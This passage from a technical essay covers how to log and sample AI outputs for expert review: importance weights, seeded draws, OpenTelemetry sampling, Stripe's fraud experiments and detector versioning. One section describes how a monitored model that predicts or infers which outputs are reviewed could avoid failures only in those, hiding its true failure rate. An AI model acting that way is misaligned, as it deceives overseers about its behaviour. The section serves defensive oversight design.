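If the operator only wanted to estimate the total number of failures, the original rule would be no better than ignoring the detector and sampling uniformly. Its advantage is that experts find 1,203 failures that can be acted on, instead of 27. The operator has to divide the same reviews between finding failures and counting them. The third rule, which halves the original probability for flagged outputs and doubles it for the others, seems a sensible compromise because it gets most of the possible gain in accuracy and still finds half as many failures as the original.

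The best ratio depends on failure rates that the operator doesn't know yet. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy predictions of reward directly makes the estimate noisier, and they recommend pulling the predictions towards their average, more strongly when they are noisier. Here the uncertainty matters little, because the interval of 600 to 8,800 missed failures puts the best ratio between about 8 and 31, far below 200.

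The paper also shows that when probabilities are tiny and data is scarce, a logging policy that never takes some actions can have a lower mean squared error than one that covers everything, because the omission causes less error than the huge weights would. The same is true over one day in the example with a floor of 0.0001, where including the unflagged outputs gives a standard error of 5,480 and ignoring them makes the total only 3,000 too low. This result could mislead an overseer, because over thirty days the standard error of the daily average falls to 1,000 while the omission is still 3,000. An operator who ignored those outputs would also be unable to tell whether the omission was 3,000 or 30,000.

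### Separating the probability from the draw

The Decision Service sets probabilities and makes the random draw in separate layers of code. In the lower layer, an exploration policy takes the context and returns a probability for each possible action. The upper layer picks an action at random from that distribution. In a review pipeline built this way, the lower layer would return 0.2 for review and 0.8 for no review when an output is flagged. The software can always log the probability because it is computed before the draw, unlike in Thompson sampling.

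For each decision, the upper layer starts a new pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. The seed combines the event's key with an ID for the application, so the same event always produces the same draw. The service also records which policy made each decision and keeps a copy of that policy, so developers can rerun any decision exactly. Agarwal and colleagues say that early in the MSN deployment, they correctly traced the cause of a faulty model only after they had made the system fully reproducible.

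Seeded draws would let an auditor check whether an oversight pipeline followed its recorded selection probabilities. For example, suppose a flagged output had a 0.2 probability of review. The auditor could recompute its random number and find that it was 0.137, which is below 0.2, so the output should have gone to review. If the log shows that it didn't, something other than the draw affected the selection.

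Seeding also keeps the logged probability correct when an output is processed twice. Suppose a server crashes and then processes a flagged output again. If it draws a fresh random number, the output gets two chances and its inclusion probability rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, but the logged value is still 0.2. With a seeded draw, both attempts give the same result.

The Decision Service includes the application ID in the seed so that draws in different applications aren't correlated. Likewise, a pipeline with an audit and a flag review needs the name of the route in the seed. Otherwise both routes would use the same number for each output, and their draws wouldn't be independent. If the seed contains a conversation's ID but not the output's, every output in the conversation shares one draw.

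### One random number for several stages

Operators sometimes want a shared draw. When a request passes through several programs, each one writes a record called a span, and all the spans from one request form a trace. Storing every span is expensive, so engineers keep only a sample. If each program made its own draw, most of the surviving traces would have gaps. The *TraceState* specification from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for such records, solves this with "consistent probability sampling", in which the programs use the same draw.

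Every program uses the same random value R for a given trace. R has 56 bits, so it is a whole number from 0 to 2⁵⁶ − 1. It comes from the last seven bytes of the trace's ID or from a separate field called rv. Each program converts its own sampling probability p into a rejection threshold,

T = (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶

and keeps the span if R ≥ T. (Unlike a detector's threshold, T applies to a random number, not a score.) A kept span carries T in a field called th, as a hexadecimal number without its trailing zeros.

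OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* works through the value th:c. The digit c stands for 12. Extended to 14 digits it becomes c0000000000000, which is 12/16 of 2⁵⁶, so the program rejects 75% of traces and keeps 25%. The adjusted count, the number of spans that each kept span represents, is

2⁵⁶ / (2⁵⁶ − T) = 1/0.25 = 4

This is the usual weight, 1/p. Another example in the same document has an rv of 6e6d1a75832a2f, which is 43.1% of 2⁵⁶. A program keeps that trace if the program's sampling probability is at least 56.9%, so a program that uses th:c drops it.

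| Intended probability | th | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | c | 4 |
| 0.2 | cccd | 5.00008 |
| 0.001 | ffbe77 | 1,000.01 |

The last two rows are the review probabilities from the million-output example. Neither has an exact hexadecimal form, so the software rounds the threshold, by default to four significant digits. The rounding causes no error in the weights, because the analyst computes them from th, which holds the rounded threshold that the program applied.

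OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification has no value for a probability of zero. A sampler that keeps everything has a threshold of 0 and a flag marking its counts as reliable. A sampler that drops everything has no threshold, and its flag is set to false.

#### Why the samples are nested

OpenTelemetry gives the example of a website whose front end keeps every trace, whose storage service keeps 1 in 10, and whose cache keeps 1 in 1,000. Any R high enough for the cache is also high enough for the other two, so whenever the cache keeps its span, the whole trace is kept, and 1 trace in 1,000 is complete. With independent draws, the storage service would keep only a tenth of the traces that the cache kept, and 1 in 10,000 would be complete.

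The same nesting changes how probabilities combine across successive stages. With the earlier rates of 0.1 for traffic sampling and 0.2 for queue admission, a flagged output has a 0.02 chance of passing both stages if they draw independently. If both stages compare the same R with their own thresholds, every flagged output that passes the first also passes the second, so the probability is 0.1, the smaller of the two rates. An analyst who multiplied the rates in this shared-R case would use a weight of 50 instead of 10.

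To cut the sample further, a later stage has to raise the threshold. OpenTelemetry describes two ways to do so. A proportional sampler multiplies the incoming probability by a fixed factor and sets the threshold to match. With a factor of 0.2, for example, a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.02. An equalizing sampler brings spans that arrive with different probabilities down to a common one, so outputs that arrive at 0.5 and 0.1 could all leave at 0.05.

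A later stage must not lower the threshold, because it can't recover what an earlier stage discarded. If a stage selects with an unknown probability, it must erase th, the recorded threshold, which leaves the span without an adjusted count. The same treatment would be right for an output that somebody picked by hand.

In an oversight pipeline, using one random draw R per conversation would let experts see related outputs together. If flagged outputs have a selection probability of 0.2 and unflagged outputs 0.001, any draw that selects a conversation's unflagged outputs would also select its flagged ones. However, sampling whole conversations has higher variance.

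#### Status in 2026

In August 2026, these fields still had "Development" status in OpenTelemetry, as did the new sampler in the *Tracing SDK* specification. An older sampler, TraceIdRatioBased, is officially stable but deprecated. Nobody specified its exact algorithm, so versions in different programming languages may choose differently for the same trace. Developers of OpenTelemetry libraries must not change or remove it before 1 January 2027.

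Some software already uses the new method. Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* reports that the current Java version writes th on the first span of a sampled trace, while OpenTelemetry describes its own JavaScript package as experimental. The arithmetic is simple enough for an oversight team to copy without waiting for the standard, but the team's existing monitoring tools may not fill in th.

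### Keeping the draw secret from the model

Weighting by 1/p works only if the draw is unrelated to whether an output is a failure, after accounting for what the selection rule used. Douglas and colleagues call this condition unconfoundedness and say it holds in their setting because the designer randomises the actions. It would no longer hold if a model could predict the draw.

Suppose the model could predict which unflagged outputs experts would read. It would need to avoid failures only in those 990 of the 990,000. The experts would find no failures, so the detector's recall would appear to be 100%, even though the model would still produce about 2,997 unflagged failures. The logged probability of 0.001 would be accurate, so testing the draws against the stated rates would not reveal the problem.

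If training penalises the failures that reviewers find, and something in the model's input is correlated with the draw for review, training could teach the model to behave well only when that signal is present, even if the model doesn't plan anything.

Neither of the systems described above is designed to hide its draws. Anyone who has the event key, the application ID and the code can compute a draw in the Decision Service. In consistent sampling, every program that handles the request must have access to R, which travels in the request's headers. OpenTelemetry also writes th in the headers only when a program has decided to keep the trace, so its presence reveals the decision. Exposing this information is harmless for a storage server, which works the same way whether or not anyone records it. But an AI agent running code inside the same system might be able to read those headers and act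 on them.

The usual cryptographic tool for this is a keyed hash function, which takes the output's ID and a secret key and returns a number that nobody without the key can predict. The log stores a label for the key, and an auditor who has the key can reproduce every draw. To show outsiders that it didn't switch keys to avoid awkward selections, the operator can publish a hash of each day's key in the morning and the key itself after that day's draws. The monitored model must not be able to read the key from the machine it runs on, or to choose an output's ID based on how the draw will turn out.

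The model can know the review rate without biasing the estimate. If it learns that experts read one unflagged output in 1,000, it may behave more cautiously, but the weighted total will still be an unbiased estimate of the failures it actually produces. The result of the draw, however, needs to stay hidden from the model even after the draw is made. If a pipeline holds back selected outputs until an expert has read them, an agent can infer from the delay that it was selected. When one draw covers a whole conversation, the agent can also infer that experts will read the rest.

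## Detector score and threshold

In the million-output example, an output's chance of review depends only on whether the detector flagged it. If the log stores only the flag, readers can't tell how far the score was from the threshold or whether a different threshold would have changed the flag.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and the log also has the scores. The flagged outputs might then divide up like this:

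| Score | Flagged outputs | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3,000 | 600 | 440 | 2,200 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 3,000 | 600 | 560 | 2,800 |

We can work out from this that a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged 6,000 outputs, including 5,000 failures. Precision would have risen from 60% to 83%, and recall would have fallen from 67% to 56%. Without the scores, we would know only that 1,200 of the 2,000 reviewed outputs were failures, which wouldn't help us choose a new threshold.

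A lower threshold is harder to evaluate. For a threshold of 0.5, we need labels for outputs that scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and the pipeline reviewed those at a rate of only 0.001. If there were 20,000 of them, experts read about 20. Suppose two of the three missed failures they found were in this group. The new threshold would then flag 30,000 outputs and catch an estimated 8,000 of the 9,000 failures, for a recall of 89% and a precision of 27%. But this estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only two failures in the group. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 2 is about 0.24 to 7.2, so the group could contain about 240 to 7,200 failures.

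### How Stripe measured the fraud it blocked

Stripe, the payments company, had a similar gap in its data, but above the threshold. Its fraud model scores every payment, and Stripe blocks those that score above the threshold. When a fraudulent payment goes through, the card's owner usually disputes it, so Stripe learns that it was fraudulent. Nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent.

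Manapat describes the trouble this caused in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a talk he gave while a manager at Stripe. In his account, the company trains a model at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September. It tests the model on October's payments because disputes can take two months to arrive. The results look good, so the company starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. A year later it repeats the procedure on new data, and the new model performs much worse, both in testing and in live use.

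Manapat doubts that changes in fraudsters' methods could explain such a large drop. The old model had been blocking fraud all year, so the new one had far fewer examples to learn from. In a summary of the talk, Manapat adds that the new model would be biased towards the kinds of fraud the old one let through. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, says such a model would "forget" how to detect the kinds the old one blocked. A detector of AI failures could deteriorate in the same way if its developers retrained it only on the failures it missed.

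Stripe's first remedy was to let through 5% of the payments that scored above 50, chosen uniformly at random. Manapat illustrates this with numbers that he calls "fake":

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Outcome known | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each, 1/p | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

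The estimated precision is 4,000/5,000 = 80%. The estimated recall of a rule that blocks everything above 50 is 80,000/90,000 = 89%. During the test, Stripe would have let 4,000 of those 80,000 frauds through, so it would have stopped about 76,000 of the 90,000, or 84%.

Stripe's *How we built it* puts real fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments, compared with 9% in the illustration. If both kinds of fraud were 90 times rarer, the test would let through about 44 frauds instead of 4,000, and the standard error on the number of frauds above the threshold would rise from 1.5% of the estimate to about 15%.

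The test also costs money, because Stripe knowingly accepts some fraud. A uniform 5% rule lets through the same share of payments scoring 100, which are almost certainly fraudulent, as of payments scoring 51, which could be fraudulent or legitimate. Stripe therefore replaced the single rate with a propensity curve, a function that gives the probability of letting a payment through at each score. The probability is 1 below the threshold and falls as the score rises above it, to perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at a score of 100.

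### Three thresholds from one log

For each payment, Stripe logged an ID, the score, the propensity, the original action and the selected action. The original action is what the threshold alone would have done, and the selected action is what Stripe did after the random draw. If it let the payment through, it could add the outcome later. Manapat's slides give six payments as an example:

| ID | Score | Probability of allowing | Original action | Selected action | Outcome |
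|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | allow | allow | legitimate |
| 2 | 45 | 1 | allow | allow | fraud |
| 3 | 55 | 0.30 | block | block | unknown |
| 4 | 65 | 0.20 | block | allow | fraud |
| 5 | 100 | 0.0005 | block | block | unknown |
| 6 | 60 | 0.25 | block | allow | legitimate |

The propensity here is the probability of allowing a payment, and it's easy to apply it to the wrong action. The sample code on the slides mistakenly blocks a payment if the random number is below the propensity, which would block every payment with a score below 50. The table correctly uses the propensity as the probability of allowing a payment.

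To evaluate a threshold, we keep the four payments whose outcome is known and weight each by 1/p. Payments 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, payment 4 has a weight of 5, and payment 6 has a weight of 4. The two frauds, payments 2 and 4, have a total weight of 6.

| Block if score is above | Total weight blocked | Weight of blocked frauds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
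| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

In the example, Stripe used only the threshold of 50. Analysts can also use the same log to test a new fraud model. They score the four payments with the new model but keep the old weights, because the weights depend on how Stripe chose which payments to let through.

The illustration shows little beyond the arithmetic because it rests on only four outcomes, two of them frauds. If Stripe had blocked payment 4, the estimated recall at a threshold of 50 would have been 0 instead of 0.83. If Stripe had let payment 5 through and it had turned out to be fraud, its weight of 2,000 would have raised the estimate above 0.999.

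Manapat suggests measuring this uncertainty by bootstrapping. The analyst draws rows from the table at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the original, then recomputes the precision and recall. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. With these four rows, recall at the threshold of 50 would be 0 in about a quarter of the repetitions and 1 in another quarter. Manapat says the method makes sense for a table with tens of millions of rows.

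Stripe's results on real data were also unstable at first. When the company plotted precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the lines jumped because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could change the result when it entered or left the window. Bootstrapping does not reveal this instability while the window contains no such payment.

Repeated attempts cause another problem, because a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times. If each attempt has a separate 0.2 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Weighting that success by 5 would count one theft as five. Manapat's answer is to make one draw for the whole payment session and then allow or block every attempt in it. Users of an AI model can also reword a blocked request until it works. An operator who lets some flagged outputs through at random should therefore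 make one draw per conversation, or per user if people start new conversations to try again.

### Why the threshold needs its own field

Stripe's five fields don't include the threshold. The six payments show that it was between 45 and 55, because the original action was "allow" at 45 and "block" at 55, but they don't show that it was 50. The omission hardly matters if everyone knows the threshold and it never changes.

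The threshold often changes or differs between users. Stripe's *Supported attributes* says that by default a score of 65 or above counts as elevated risk and a score of 75 or above as the highest risk. Businesses can adjust both thresholds, so a payment marked "elevated" at one business might have counted as normal at another. An AI company would have the same problem if it used a lower threshold for questions about biology than for questions about cooking.

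In the million-output example, suppose the operator raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 at midday. An output with a score of 0.75 has a 0.2 probability of review in the morning and 0.001 in the afternoon. If the log has the score and the threshold for each output, an analyst can see why the probability changed and check that the flag was set correctly.

The log should also record whether a score equal to the threshold is flagged. In Manapat's talk, Stripe blocks payments that score above 50, while its current risk levels start at 65 and 75, inclusive. When scores are whole numbers, as in these examples, many payments can fall exactly on the threshold. Rounding can create the same confusion, since a score of 0.6996 stored as 0.70 would appear to have reached a threshold of 0.7 even though the detector didn't flag the output.

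A reported score may differ from the one the model produced. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the company modifies the score it reports for a small subset of payments to measure false positives and recall and to collect data for new models. Stripe therefore still seems to be running a version of the same experiment. A lower reported score would presumably get a payment past a business's threshold. A pipeline that did this would have to log both scores, since the original describes the output and the modified one determines what happens to it.

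### Drawing the threshold at random

An operator can also randomise the threshold itself. If the pipeline draws a threshold T for each output, uniformly between 0.6 and 0.9, the probability that it flags an output with score s is

Pr(flag | s) = (s − 0.6)/0.3 for s between 0.6 and 0.9

If the pipeline draws a threshold T for each output, uniformly from a range centered on 0.75, the probability of flagging an output is 0 for scores below the range and 1 for scores above it. An output with a score of 0.75 is flagged whenever T is at or below 0.75, which happens half the time. This is equivalent to using a propensity curve that rises in a straight line across the range, and other distributions of T produce other curves. If the pipeline instead draws one T per hour, all of that hour's outputs share it, so a day has only 24 independent draws, however many outputs there are.

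Randomising the threshold gives the analyst a choice of weights. Suppose the pipeline still reviews flagged outputs with probability 0.2 and unflagged ones with probability 0.001. An output with a score of 0.75 then has an inclusion probability of

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.1005

If it gets reviewed, the analyst can give it a weight of 5 (if flagged) or 1,000 (if not), or a weight of 1/0.1005 ≈ 10 in either case. Both methods are unbiased, but for 1,000 failures with this score, the standard error is about 95 with the common weight and 710 with the separate ones. Computing the common weight requires the score and the distribution of T, not just the flag.

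### Random reserves at Bing

The mainline reserves in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, the advertising paper by Bottou and colleagues, are thresholds of this kind. Bing gives each ad a score based on the advertiser's bid and the predicted chance of a click. An ad can appear in the prominent "mainline" positions only if its score reaches the reserve.

For each page, the software drew a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and multiplied all the mainline reserves by

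m = ρ · exp(−σ²/2 + σε)

Here ρ is the average multiplier and σ controls how widely the multipliers vary. With ρ = 1 and σ = 0.3, the reserves were unchanged on average, and 95% of the multipliers were between 0.52 and 1.74. The experimenters collected 22 million pages over five weeks.

To estimate the effect of other settings, ρ* and σ*, they weighted each page by

w = p(m; ρ*, σ*) / p(m; ρ, σ)

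where p is the probability density of the multiplier. This is the usual weighting by 1/p, except that the new policy is also random, so its own density goes on top. For reserves that are 18% lower on average (ρ* = 0.82), a page that drew a multiplier of 0.8 gets a weight of about 1.19. A page that drew 1.5 gets only 0.30, because the new settings would seldom produce such a high reserve.

The estimates for that 18% cut are the ones that closely matched a live test. The experimenters could use the same log to answer several other questions:

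- They could estimate the effect of reserves that depend on the search. A search for "car insurance" has more advertising potential than one for "common cause principle", so a different reserve may suit each.
- They could change σ*, to find out how much randomisation they could afford in later experiments.
- They could estimate the effect of a fixed reserve with no randomisation. Setting σ* close to zero gives very noisy results, so they estimated the outcome at two levels of variance, ν and 2ν, and extrapolated to zero with Y₀ ≈ 2Y_ν − Y_2ν. This works if the outcome changes smoothly with the reserve.

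The last of these would help an operator who wants to randomise for a month and then choose a fixed threshold. The experiment made no significant difference to clicks or revenue per page.

Bottou and colleagues then improved the estimates without collecting more data. Users don't see the reserve, and many multipliers would have put the same ads on the page. So the researchers worked out the range of multipliers that would have produced each page's ads, and replaced the ratio of densities with the ratio of the probabilities of that range. This gave accurate estimates for a wider range of reserves. Similarly, the common weight of 10 in the previous example is more accurate because the exact value of T doesn't affect whether an output is a failure.

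In a second experiment, with 12 million pages over four weeks, they randomised the reserves together with a setting that controls how strongly predicted clicks affect the ranking. They used the data to choose both settings for different groups of searches, but they warn that exploring each additional setting requires more data.

### Thresholds that the log doesn't cover

At Bing, the uncertainty grew sharply for reserves outside the range that the experiment had explored. More data of the same kind would have helped little, because the random multipliers seldom fell there. To distinguish this problem from an ordinary shortage of data, Bottou and colleagues discard records whose weight is above a ceiling and average the remaining weights over all the records, counting the discarded ones as zero. If the log covers the new policy well, the average is close to 1. An average of 0.9 means that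 a tenth of the new policy's choices would be ones that the experiment explored poorly. If each outcome lies between 0 and some maximum M, those choices add between 0 and 0.1M to the new policy's average outcome.

The ceiling therefore gives us a range for the number of missed failures instead of a precise-looking count that is too low. If we apply a ceiling of 100 to the million-output example, only the flagged outputs remain, and their weights add up to 10,000 out of 1,000,000. The number of missed failures could be anywhere from 0 to 990,000, which is too wide a range to be useful for estimating recall.

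Whether the threshold has to be random depends on what the analyst wants to know. An expert's judgement of an output doesn't depend on the threshold, so if outputs were selected for review at random, an analyst can apply any threshold to the logged scores and recompute the flags. Bottou and colleagues call this replaying the data. Replaying requires knowing every step between the change and the result. Measuring how users respond to blocking still requires random blocking, because nobody knows the rule behind their responses.

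The following table applies this to the million-output example, where the threshold is 0.7.

| Question | Can an analyst answer it from the log? |
|---|---|
| Precision and recall at 0.8 | Yes, mostly from the 2,000 reviews of flagged outputs |
| Precision and recall at 0.5 | Yes, but with only about 20 reviews between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| The same, if experts read only flagged outputs | No |
| Effect of blocking on users at a score of 0.75, with T random between 0.6 and 0.9 | Yes, since the pipeline blocks half of these outputs |
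| Effect of blocking on users at a score of 0.95, with the same T | No, since it blocks all of them |

The log can't show how people would react to a change in the threshold. The Bing estimates assume that users and advertisers don't respond to the new reserves, although advertisers could raise or lower their bids. Users whose requests are blocked more often may start to phrase them differently. If developers train a model to avoid the detector's flags, it may learn to produce failures that score just below the new threshold. The same score can also mean something different in a new version of the detector.

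### Reviewing and blocking

Stripe knows the outcomes below its threshold and has to sample above it. An overseer, by contrast, has many labels above the threshold and few below it, so the probability of review should rise with the score, without dropping suddenly just below the threshold.

In the example, the operator could raise the review probability from 0.001 to 0.02 for outputs that score between 0.5 and 0.7. Experts would then read 400 of these outputs instead of 20. To keep the workload the same, the operator could cut the rate for flagged outputs from 0.2 to 0.162. If the 0.5 to 0.7 group contains 2,000 failures, the standard error of the estimate of that count falls from about 1,410 to 310, which is low enough to evaluate a threshold of 0.5. The standard error for the total of 9,000 failures also falls, from 1,740 to about 1,060, but experts find about 1,013 failures instead of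 1,203.

An operator that blocks flagged outputs can still do all of this, because experts can read the blocked text. Stripe, by contrast, must let a payment through to learn whether it was fraudulent.

The operator needs to release flagged outputs only if it wants to know how blocking affects users, such as how many give up when the detector blocks a harmless answer. It could limit the release to borderline cases by lowering the release probability as the score rises, as Stripe does. For example, it could release 30% of outputs that score just above 0.7, a smaller share at higher scores, and none above 0.9 or in the most serious categories.

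Like Stripe, the operator would have to log both the original action and the selected one. If the experiment releases outputs that include 300 of the 6,000 flagged failures, and the log records only that the pipeline allowed them, an analyst would assume the detector had missed those failures. The analyst would then calculate its recall as 5,700/9,000 = 63% instead of 67%.

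## Detector version and the inputs it saw

A score depends on the detector as well as the text. Suppose the operator of the million-output pipeline replaces the detector at midday. The new version scores every output 0.1 lower than the old one would, but ranks the outputs in the same order, and the threshold stays at 0.7. If the mix of outputs is the same all day, the scores relate to failures as follows.

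| Score | Failure rate, old version | Failure rate, new version | Failure rate, whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 25% | 73% | 46% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 73% | 93% | 83% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 93% | no outputs | 93% |

An analyst who doesn't know about the change would conclude that 46% of outputs scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 are failures, which is wrong for both versions. The detector's recall would appear to be 61%, although it was 67% in the morning and 56% in the afternoon. The estimate of 9,000 total failures is still sound, because it depends only on the review probabilities and the labels. To draw any conclusion about the detector or its threshold, the analyst needs to know which version scored each output.

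### What identifies a version

For a trained classifier, three things determine the score that a given text receives:

- The weights are the numbers that the classifier learned in training.
- Preprocessing turns the text into the classifier's input. If it keeps only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), a dangerous final paragraph in a long answer never reaches the classifier. Raising the limit changes the scores even if the weights stay the same.
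- Calibration converts the classifier's raw result z into a score. One common formula is 1/(1 + e^(−z/c)), where developers choose c to make the scores match observed failure rates. With c = 1, a raw result of 1.39 becomes a score of 0.80. With c = 2, it becomes 0.67, and the pipeline no longer flags the output.

A language-model detector is a general-purpose model given an output and instructions for judging it. Its version includes the exact model, the prompt, the rubric (the judging criteria), the decoding settings and the rule for choosing which part of the transcript to show the model.

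The choice of model can greatly affect scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade the same 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised the average score by 45 points, and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. The twelve models' average scores were up to 219 points apart, although all twelve correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. This is a single-author preprint about essays, so the size of these differences may not carry over to safety detectors. The models also ran on a hosted platform, so changes in its software may explain part of the differences.

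Small changes to the prompt can also change the verdict. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models repeatedly judged which of two responses was better. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Yagubyan had deliberately picked responses of similar quality, which makes reversals more likely.

Decoding settings control how the model turns its probabilities into text. The main one is temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. Some detectors use the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score. If that probability is 0.6 at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative is "no", it becomes 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5. The log should therefore record the temperature and whether the score is the probability before or after temperature is applied.

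Changing the model can force a change in settings. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) tested OpenAI models as graders of students' programming work. GPT-4.1 could run at temperature 0, but the GPT-5 models in the test required at least 1. Over five runs on the same work, GPT-4.1 never changed its confidence labels, while GPT-5 changed 7.9% of them.

The log should show whether the detector received the user's earlier messages, the operator's instructions, any tool results and the model's private reasoning, as well as the last reply. It should also show where the software cut the text if it was too long. A detector that receives only the last reply might get "Yes, double the amount and seal the container", which is harmless advice if the conversation is about pickles but dangerous if it is about explosives.

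### An ID with every decision

The Decision Service uses a unique ID to record which policy made each decision. On MSN, Agarwal and colleagues deployed a new model every five minutes, or up to 288 a day. The time of a decision wouldn't reliably identify the model, because servers download new models at intervals and two servers could be using different ones at the same moment. An oversight team that introduces a new detector gradually will also have two versions running at once.

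The ID has to refer to something fixed. Sunkavalli warns that several providers' model names are aliases, which can start pointing to a new model without the name changing. Where a provider offers a dated version, the operator should request it and log the date. For prompts, preprocessing code and its own weights, the operator can log a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file.

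An operator can't compute a hash of weights on another company's servers, but it can regularly send the hosted model the same set of texts and compare the scores. Sunkavalli calculates that scoring 20 essays before and after each version change would usually have revealed four of the five changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

### Inputs that change after the decision

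Agarwal and colleagues warn against storing a feature, a fact that a policy uses, as a reference to a database entry that another process updates. Someone who looks up the entry later may find a value that the policy never had, or no entry at all. At MSN, independent processes could update readers' browsing histories and click statistics. In the researchers' tests, changed and deleted features made estimates of a policy's performance less accurate.

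This mistake could easily occur in an oversight pipeline. Suppose a detector's score depends partly on how many of a user's earlier outputs it has flagged. At ten in the morning the count is 0, an output scores 0.65, and its review probability is 0.001. The random draw selects it, and an expert finds a failure. By evening, the detector has flagged six more outputs from the same user. An analyst who looks up the count then finds 6, recomputes the score as 0.85, and assumes that the review probability was 0.2.

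The failure now counts as 5 failures instead of 1,000. If this happens to one of the three missed failures in the million-output example, the estimated total falls from 9,000 to 8,005 and the detector's recall appears to rise from 67% to 75%. Such errors tend to make the detector look better than it is, because users whose outputs fail are also likely to collect more flags. The bias is worse if experts' findings also raise the flag count, since the recomputed score then partly reflects the label it is supposed to predict.

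A conversation ID can cause the same problem. If the detector scored the third reply and the conversation continued to the fortieth, looking up the ID later returns text that was not in the detector's input.

The log therefore needs either the values themselves or a reference to a copy that can't change. The Decision Service saves space by sending repeated context, such as an article's features, in full only occasionally and sending references in between. An oversight pipeline could similarly store each version of a long system prompt once and put its hash in every record that uses it.

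Agarwal and colleagues' rule is to record the context, action and probability at the time of the decision, because the probability is correct only for the context and policy that produced it. If software collects these at different times, the log may combine values that never occurred together. An expert's label can be added to the record a week later, as rewards are in the Decision Service.

### Can the scores be recomputed?

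Some of this storage may be unnecessary if the scores can be recomputed from the texts and the detector. For a small classifier on the operator's own machines, the weights, preprocessing and calibration should reproduce the score to a few decimal places, as long as the original inputs are still available.

Reconstructing the inputs may be harder than running the classifier. TrackRevenue, a company that used the Decision Service, had a feature based on click statistics that gave older clicks less weight. Agarwal and colleagues tried to reproduce it with their own software and needed several weeks to get consistent results, partly because TrackRevenue had changed its method over time.

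An operator using a hosted model as a detector may lose access to it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider restricted it as a "legacy" model. Sunkavalli had already logged the model's Portuguese scores, but the study has no English scores for it. An operator who had planned to recompute old scores could not do so after losing access.

#### Repeated runs of the same model

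Even a model that is still available may not give the same answer twice. Its answers usually aren't repeatable even at a temperature of 0, when it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the result of each addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

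The solution is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers with standard software and one answer with the modified version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this method to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. An operator that runs its own detector can therefore make it repeatable, though this makes it slower. The operator should also record the hardware, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs varied with the type and number of processors even when the model was set to choose the most probable token. Higher numerical precision greatly reduced this variation.

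Disagreement between runs varies widely with the task. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that repeated grading at a temperature of 0 gave identical marks for 89–94% of structured questions but only about 10% of essays.

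Other results show more consistent scoring. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models that judged one criterion at a time scored consistently across repeated runs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.886 to 0.969 (1 is perfect agreement). Average scores in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle text and images, barely changed when a judge model scored the same outputs three times. A stable average is weaker evidence that selection is stable, though, because changes in individual scores can cancel out.

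The problem persists with newer models. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade each of 52 research submissions four times, because a change in one part of the grading can reverse the overall result.

If an analyst calculates review probabilities from recomputed scores, small disagreements with the original scores can cause large errors. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 flagged outputs that were reviewed now score just below the threshold, and 10 of those 40 are failures. The analyst would give those 10 failures a weight of 1,000 instead of 5. The estimated total would rise from 9,000 to 18,950, even though the recomputed flags match the originals for 98% of the 2,000 outputs.

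Recomputing scores is still useful for other purposes, such as testing a new detector on old outputs. The new scores need their own field, with the detector version and the date they were computed, so that they don't overwrite the scores that determined the selection.

### Recorded and recomputed probabilities in training

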